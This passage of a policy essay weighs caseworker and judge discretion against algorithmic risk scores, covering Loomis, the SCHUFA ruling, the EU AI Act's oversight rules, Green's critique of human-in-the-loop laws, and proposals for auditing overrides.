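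In a more defensible version of case-by-case judgment, the official looks for facts that make a person an exception. A judge can ask why a defendant missed court and learn that he was in the hospital. A checklist with no box for hospital stays can't take that into account. But this discretion helps the defendant only if the judge asks the question and weighs the answer sensibly.

Other objections to algorithms apply equally to people. Narayanan describes a long-standing argument that jailing someone for a crime he might commit fails to respect him as a responsible agent. If that is right, a judge who detains a man on a hunch wrongs him as much as one who relies on a score, so removing the software wouldn't answer the objection.

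The case for individual judgment is stronger when a professional must interpret a standard and apply it to the facts of a case, rather than predict what someone will do. Knowing how similar people later behaved doesn't settle whether a caller's story amounts to neglect under state law, or how much a 19-year-old was to blame.

### One mistake repeated everywhere

Some philosophers argue that a tool's arbitrary mistakes become a more serious moral problem when many organizations use the same tool. Suppose that 1,000 qualified people each apply to five job-training programs, and that every program wrongly rejects 10 percent of qualified applicants. There will be about 500 wrongful rejections, but they can fall on people in very different ways:

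| | Each program errs independently | All five use the same tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections | About 500 | 500 |
| People with at least one | About 410 | 100 |
| People whom every program rejects | Almost certainly none | 100 |

If the five programs share a tool, its errors shut 100 qualified people out of all five, whereas an applicant rejected through independent errors can expect to get in somewhere else. More competition between software companies may not help much, because rival tools trained on the same data can make the same mistakes. A possible remedy is to keep several models that are equally accurate overall but wrong about different people, and pick one at random for each decision.

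Zacka wants agencies to employ people with a range of outlooks, partly because colleagues who see the job differently notice different things and can offer a second opinion. This deliberately creates the variation between decision-makers that critics of discretion call noise. Such variation helps people who get several chances and harms those who get only one. Most people subject to these decisions get only one, since a defendant, for example, can't take his bail hearing to another court. They have to get a second opinion through an appeal or from another official in the same agency, but a client may deal only with an official who focuses on enforcing the rules.

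The argument also depends on human errors being independent, and often they aren't. Staff at the Boston Housing Authority, for example, shared a prejudice and steered the better apartments to elderly white tenants. Unlike a shared prejudice, a software error can be corrected for everyone at once, but somebody has to notice it first, which in Arkansas took a lawsuit.

### Is accuracy the right measure?

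Studies that compare people with algorithms usually measure which predicts better, but Wang and colleagues argue that a good prediction may still be a bad guide to action. They use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and make decisions about that person based on the prediction. They identified 47 possible examples, chose eight important ones, and tested each against seven objections. They found at least partial evidence for every objection in every case, and concluded that such systems should count as illegitimate unless their developers can show otherwise.

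In one example, an algorithm predicted which patients would have to return to the hospital. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk, which was true in the records because doctors were more likely to send them to intensive care, where they got better treatment. If a hospital had given these patients less care because of their low scores, it would have taken away the treatment that lowered their risk.

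Another objection is that a decision usually has goals beyond the outcome being predicted. Narayanan, who also co-wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, connects this to a 1959 paper by the political scientist Charles Lindblom. Lindblom argued that administrators can't rank their values in the abstract. They find out how much safety they would give up for speed only when they choose between particular policies. An algorithm needs its goal in advance, so someone has to rank the values before anyone has seen what that ranking leads to.

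The critique is less damaging to decision support than to automation. Wang and colleagues say that their analysis applies more strongly the more closely a system fits their definition, and a score that a screening team discusses along with a caller's report fits it loosely. Their standard is also hard for people to meet. Officials also work from incomplete records, confuse what they can measure with what matters, and rarely learn what would have happened if they had decided differently.

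People can also excuse poor judgment by appealing to aims that a score omits. A judge who predicts badly can always say she was pursuing something other than prediction. Her claim is stronger if she named the aim when she made the decision and if the law allows her to pursue it.

### Two applicants with the same score

Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, model a common way of sharing out scarce help. An agency sorts people into ranked bands and helps them band by band, starting with the highest, until its resources run out partway through a band. In the model, everyone in that last band has the same chance of getting help, although they may differ in many ways that the band doesn't capture.

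Suppose a city pays three months' rent for people who might lose their homes. It has money for one more applicant, and two remain, Ana and Ben. Both have low incomes and have missed three rent payments, and the tool estimates that each has a 30 percent chance of entering a shelter within a year. Ana missed her payments because her employer closed, and she starts a new job in ten weeks. Ben missed his because he stopped opening his mail after his wife died.

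A defender of discretion would say that the score leaves out the most important fact, which is how much help would lower each person's risk. The caseworker thinks paying the rent would reduce Ana's risk from 30 to 5 percent, because she only needs to get through the next ten weeks. It would reduce Ben's only from 30 to 25 percent, because he would probably ignore the next bill too. By these estimates, the money would do five times as much good if it went to Ana. The caseworker might also find Ben a weekly visitor, which nobody choosing by score alone would have considered.

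A critic would ask how the caseworker knows all this. Ana may simply be better than Ben at telling her story, and the new job may fall through. Another caseworker might have pitied Ben and paid his rent. A coin toss would at least treat them equally. By the caseworker's own figures, it would reduce the risk by 15 percentage points on average.

Whether the caseworker can do better than the coin depends on how often she picks the person who would benefit more. If she is right in 70 percent of such pairs, the average reduction is

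0.7 × 25 + 0.3 × 5 = 19 percentage points

If she is right in only 40 percent, it is 13, and the city should toss the coin. The city could find out which is closer to the truth by letting caseworkers choose in half of its tied cases, tossing a coin in the rest, and comparing how many applicants in each half later entered a shelter.

The critic could also propose adding a question to the tool about why the applicant missed the rent. That would work for common reasons such as a lost job, but less well for unusual ones, as the Polish counselors found when their form listed 22 obstacles to employment but not homelessness.

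No experiment would settle the matter if the two sides want different things from the program. Someone who thinks the city owes most to whoever is suffering most might choose Ben, even knowing that the money would prevent less homelessness. The critic can fairly reply that the city council should make that choice openly, for every applicant, rather than leave it to whichever caseworker opens the file.

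### Aims, private information and the cost of mistakes

Discretion to estimate a risk is harder to defend than discretion to decide what matters. If a decision has a single legal aim and the agency's records measure it well, a professional who predicts worse than the tool has little reason to overrule it. Bail decisions in the mid-Atlantic city came close to meeting these conditions, and Angelova and colleagues found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Sentencing has several aims, so a judge who departs from a prediction of reoffending may be doing what the law requires.

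Private information can justify departing from a prediction even when a decision has only one aim. A call screener who has just heard an allegation that the score leaves out has a much better reason to disagree with it than a bail judge relying on an impression from a five-minute video hearing. Software may narrow this advantage, since a language model could read Ana's explanation of her missed rent and request proof of the new job. Narayanan wrote in August 2025 that software able to explain its decisions, handle new situations and deal with some appeals was not close, but models have improved a lot since then. If such systems become reliable, the argument from private information will weaken, but the arguments about mercy and about who should have power over whom won't, because they don't depend on how well software reads a file.

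People who agree on the aims and the facts may still disagree about which mistakes are worse. Narayanan describes a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short jail stay is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. If they are right, a city with a better algorithm should use it to jail fewer people rather than to prevent more crime while jailing the same number.

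Scarcity also concentrates mistakes on particular people. Suppose the rent program has 100 places, with 60 applicants in the top band and 80 in the next. Under Moon and Guha's model, everyone in the top band gets help, which leaves 40 places for the 80 people in the next band, so each has a 50 percent chance. If the city cuts the program to 70 places, everyone in the top band still gets help, but the chance in the next band drops to 12.5 percent. A caseworker who makes an exception for one person in that band takes a place from someone else in it, who will probably never find out.

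## Do legal and design safeguards keep the human decision real?

Many laws protect case-by-case judgment by letting an agency use an algorithmic tool only if a person makes the decision. This preserves the professional's formal authority but does less to ensure that anyone uses it, because a person can formally decide a case by clicking "accept". Courts and legislatures have therefore had to work out what counts as a human decision.

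### A score that judges may consider but not rely on

Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offenses connected to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores, which were high on all three risk scales, and a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk scores, and imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

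Loomis argued that the scores violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He couldn't check the formula because it was a trade secret, and the scores described groups of offenders rather than him. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) upheld the sentence but set limits for future cases. A judge may consider a score when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison or how closely to supervise someone on probation. The score may not determine whether a person goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and the judge must name other factors that independently support the decision.

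Every report with a COMPAS score must also include written cautions to the judge that the company keeps its formula secret, that nobody has yet checked the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.

These limits are hard to enforce, because only the judge can say how much a score mattered. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the trial judge's later statement that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. A judge can say this sincerely and be wrong, since people often fail to notice how advice has affected them. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but wrote separately that courts may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it, a difference that a sentencing transcript seldom shows. In Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the law professor Christopher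 Slobogin predicts that, other things being equal, a high score will still make a minimum sentence much less likely.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green finds a contradiction in the ruling. A score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, so there is no reason to show a judge a score that may only support a sentence the judge would have imposed anyway. This is a strong objection to how the court decided Loomis's own appeal, but a weaker one to the ruling as a whole, which lets a score change the terms of someone's probation or keep a low-risk offender out of prison.

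Secrecy is a separate problem because, as *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) argues, a judge who can't see the reasons for a prediction can't give it the right weight. If a defendant's earlier arrests raised his score, a judge who doesn't know this may count them twice, once from the file and again through the score, much as radiologists double-counted what an AI had seen in the same X-ray. Kentucky's checklist largely avoids this problem because anyone can look up how it assigns points.

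Written limits on a tool's purpose may not prevent other uses either. The company that sells COMPAS designed it for corrections staff, but courts came to use it in sentencing. *Supervising Automated Decisions* describes a similar case in medicine. The Opioid Risk Tool, a ten-item questionnaire, was meant to help doctors identify patients who needed closer observation during treatment. Some doctors instead use it to refuse or withdraw pain medication.

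### When producing the score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorizes with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

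The word "solely" appeared to exempt a company that only calculates scores, since it can say that its clients make the decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made this argument after a lender refused a loan to a woman the court papers call OQ. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her, it told her the score and outlined its method, but would not disclose the factors or their weights.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this argument. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. A German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU was also concerned that treating only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA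 would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank would have the duty but generally not the information.

The result depends on the factual finding about what banks did with low scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A court applying the same reasoning elsewhere would look at what officials do with a tool's output as well as who signs the decision. By that standard, the job profiles that Polish counselors rarely changed look much more like automated decisions than Kentucky's bail recommendations do.

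However, the ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another, so it doesn't settle what happens when a single agency both calculates and uses the score. It also doesn't specify how often a bank must follow a score before the score becomes the decision. A high rate of agreement can't show whether loan officers deferred to SCHUFA or would have refused the same people on their own. This difference hardly matters to an applicant who wants the score explained, but it matters a good deal in judging whether loan officers still exercise discretion.

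The EU is revising the GDPR. Its member governments reached a negotiating position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that three-way negotiations among the EU institutions come next. The existing Article 22 applies until those negotiations finish.

### Laws that specify the human's role

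Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then rewrote its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The British data protection regulator had already advised that rubber-stamping doesn't count. But the Act also permits many more automated decisions, provided that people can learn about the decision, respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The tighter restrictions still apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

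Some American states restrict how health insurers deny care. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, lets only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional deny care as medically unnecessary. A Texas law of 2025 forbids reviewers to use an automated system to make such a denial, wholly or partly. These laws protect the clinician's authority, but they don't restrict targets like those naviHealth reportedly set for its care coordinators, who already had no power to deny care. State rules may also not apply to Medicare Advantage plans, because federal law overrides much state regulation of them.

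Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Some uses in public benefits, asylum and the courts count as high-risk. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Suppliers must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. The Act also requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

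None of this applies yet. A 2026 amendment delayed the high-risk rules until December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026). The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026, only one had appeared, on quality management. Mills reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) that the amendment left the duties on human oversight unchanged. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

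Making people aware of automation bias is a modest remedy. Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to check an automated system's output. The duty to give overseers authority and competence may matter more, but Article 14 doesn't require a supplier to show in a test that overseers catch mistakes.

### Green's critique of human oversight

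Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasized that people keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that all of them assume people can recognize when an algorithm is wrong, and that people mostly can't. Agencies often adopt a tool because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, a task that can be harder than making the predictions unaided.

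Green also argues that these policies make bad tools acceptable. An agency can answer every complaint about a tool's errors by pointing to the person who has the final say, and can blame that person when something goes wrong. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The police chief blamed the arrest on "sloppy" investigative work, although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The detective's work may well have been sloppy, but the department's leaders had chosen the system.

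As an alternative, Green proposes that an agency justify a tool before using it. Some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, would be banned outright. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy tool** | The tool decides all or most cases | People decide; the tool may help if tests show a benefit |
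| **Untrustworthy tool** | People decide; the tool may help if tests show a benefit | People decide alone |

The tests would measure people and the tool together, because a tool that is accurate by itself can still make decisions worse. Developers would first test laypeople in a laboratory, which is quick and harmless, and then the professionals who would use the tool. The agency would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has used a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018. City departments must report on a proposed technology's uses and effects, and the city council then accepts or rejects it.

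Defenders of human oversight can reply that the evidence is less one-sided than Green suggests. Green acknowledges one exception, the Allegheny County workers who caught many faulty scores. The later Colorado trial of a child protection score is close to the test Green demands, and the teams that had the score did better. But these findings support only the particular arrangements studied, not the general rule Green mainly argues against, that any tool is safe once a person signs the decision.

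Human involvement also has purposes besides catching errors. A claimant may want somebody who can listen to an objection and answer for the result, even if that person predicts no better than the software. Green would reply that a frontline official can't truly answer for a system that other people designed. This argument is persuasive when the official can't change anything, but less so when she can reverse the decision.

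Approval by leaders can also fail. The Robodebt proposal went to Australia's cabinet without the lawyers' warning. Publication might have exposed the problem, which is a reason to keep the public part of Green's plan. But a city council can't foresee every unusual client. Prior review is better suited to rejecting a tool that should never be used than to catching an otherwise sound tool's error in one family's case, which a caseworker with real discretion is more likely to notice.

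### Recording one's own view first

An agency can make professionals more likely to think for themselves by requiring them to record a decision before they see the tool's answer. They then have to examine the case, which protects their discretion and gives them the practice that maintains skill. Green cites experiments in which this kind of requirement improved how people worked with algorithms.

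The field evidence is less encouraging. Douglas County's screening teams worked in this order and mostly explained away scores that contradicted their judgment, so the measure could lead workers to dismiss scores too readily instead of deferring to them. It also takes time, which matters most where caseloads are heavy.

Still, these records would let an agency distinguish agreement from deference, which override rates can't do. Suppose that two offices handle 1,000 cases each, and that nobody who agrees with the tool at first later departs from it:

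| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Staff disagreed with the tool before seeing its answer | 50 | 300 |
| Staff then switched to the tool's answer | 10 | 260 |
| Overrides | 40 | 40 |

Both offices have an override rate of 4 percent. Staff in Office A mostly agreed with the tool from the start and dropped only a fifth of their disagreements with it. Staff in Office B dropped 87 percent of theirs. They may be right to defer if the tool is usually better than they are, so the agency would also have to find out how the 260 cases turned out.

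### Predictions without recommendations

An agency can show staff a risk score without recommending a decision. Since recommendations swayed Kentucky's judges, omitting the recommendation should leave professionals freer to choose. It also returns some authority to them, because they again decide how much risk is acceptable. Green includes decision support without specific recommendations among the promising ideas that need more testing.

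Removing algorithmic advice makes the outcome depend more on which official handles the case. A legislature also loses a way to influence decisions without dictating them. Kentucky's recommendations made bail more lenient, so a state that removed similar recommendations to protect judicial discretion might require money bail from more defendants. An agency should therefore consider what its staff would do without the advice before treating its removal as a safeguard.

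### Listing what the tool leaves out

The screen could state beside a child protection score that the score leaves out the new allegation and the parents' criminal records. A worwho knows this can see where information that only she has should count, and doesn't have to guess as Douglas County's caseworkers did. The notice protects her use of discretion and takes little effort to display, but designers would need to update it whenever they change the tool.

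In research that Green reviews, explaining an algorithm's predictions did not help people use them better and sometimes made people trust wrong ones, while showing how a model worked made its errors harder to detect. These findings give some reason for caution about a list of omitted facts, although such a list might work differently from the explanations tested, which covered what a model does. The list has to be specific. Wisconsin requires the same cautions for every defendant, so a judge learns that the score could be unfair but not whether it is unfair to that defendant. General warnings also give people an excuse to dismiss any score they dislike.

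### Auditing overrides

European and British guidance treats near-constant agreement with an algorithm as a sign that a decision is really automated. Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with a risk assessment in about 10 percent of cases. Such figures can prompt an inquiry, but they make poor targets, because staff who are required to override 10 percent of cases can comply by choosing them at random.

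A better audit would sample both decisions that followed the tool and decisions that did not. A reviewer who had not seen the tool's answer would decide each sampled case again, and the agency would compare the results with later outcomes where it could. This would protect discretion because agreeing with the tool would no longer avoid scrutiny, but it would be expensive because each sampled case has to be decided twice. Green also recommends tracking overrides by race, since discretion can introduce bias as well as correct it.

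Many agencies require a written reason or a supervisor's approval for every override. Green says researchers still need to evaluate this practice. It may prevent careless overrides, but it makes agreeing with the tool the easiest option. An agency could reduce that imbalance by also requiring a short reason for a random sample of agreements.

### A budget for exceptions

An agency might instead give each caseworker a fixed number of overrides that need no justification. *Budgeting Discretion* did not test such a policy, but its model helps to predict how people would use one. The threshold that a case's gain must reach in that model is

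(expected future value with *k* overrides left) − (expected future value with *k* − 1 left)

A caseworker who uses an override gives up what she would expect to gain from having it later. If she has one override and two days to use it, she gives up the gain she expects from tomorrow's case by using it today.

Two hypothetical agencies show why it matters how the gains from overrides are distributed across cases. In each, half of the cases offer no gain from an override, and the average gain across all cases is two months of stable housing. In the first agency, the other half of the cases each offer four months, and the caseworker uses her override on the first day half of the time. In the second, 45 percent of cases offer one month and 5 percent offer 31 months, perhaps because an exception prevents a disaster. That caseworker uses her override on the first day only 5 percent of the time.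 An auditor who saw her pass up almost every chance to override might think she had stopped exercising judgment, when she was saving her override for a case that mattered more.

The study's field data come from homelessness services in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014. Caseworkers placed households in emergency shelters or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more stability. They had no algorithm, so the researchers inferred the usual rule from past placements and counted departures from it as overrides.

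Caseworkers made different exceptions to the usual rule when places in transitional housing became free. After a week with about four more departures than usual from transitional housing, the odds that they would send a household to a shelter when the rule pointed to transitional housing were 19 percent lower. This fits the model, in which an exception has less of a downside when there are spare places, but it also fits the simpler idea that people are more generous when there is room. The researchers say their data can't separate the two explanations.

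A formal override budget would guarantee staff some authority and encourage them to use it, but it would also limit how often they could. A caseworker who had used all her overrides by Thursday could not override the tool for a family that arrived on Friday with a better claim. The limit would be hardest to defend where a tool makes many errors, because the number that need correcting doesn't depend on how many overrides managers have allowed.

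### A practical test

A court or auditor can judge whether a person really decides by checking whether she has time to consider the case, has information beyond the tool's output, has the power to depart from that output, is protected from penalty if she does, and has a record of sometimes doing so. The table applies these conditions to four groups of professionals.

| | Time | Other information | Power to depart | Protection from penalty | Departures |
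|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job counselors | Four minutes or less in most interviews | The interview | Yes, with a written reason | Weak: the ministry could inspect every change | Under 4% |
| Arkansas nurses | A home visit | What they saw in the home | None | Not applicable | None |
| Kentucky bail judges | A few minutes | Details from the police report | Yes, with a brief reason | Fairly good when rejecting advice to release | About two-thirds of release recommendations, for the median judge |
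| Douglas County screening teams | About 12 minutes | The new allegation and family history | Yes | No reported penalty | Yes, including closing a report that scored 19 |

Regulators enforcing a law that requires "a human decision" would notice the nurses' lack of authority, but they would notice the pressures on the counselors only if they looked at workloads and monitoring.

Among those who received a recommendation, Kentucky's judges come closest to passing the test, though they decided by telephone in only a few minutes. Their decisions were clearly their own, but the test can't show whether those decisions were good or whether skill was lost.

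Departures are the hardest condition to interpret, because a professional who agrees with a good tool may have little reason to depart from it. An agency could learn more by occasionally giving staff a practice case with a deliberately wrong score and seeing whether they notice. Allegheny's software fault accidentally gave staff wrong scores for real families. A planned test could use closed cases, so that nobody would be harmed if a screener missed the error.
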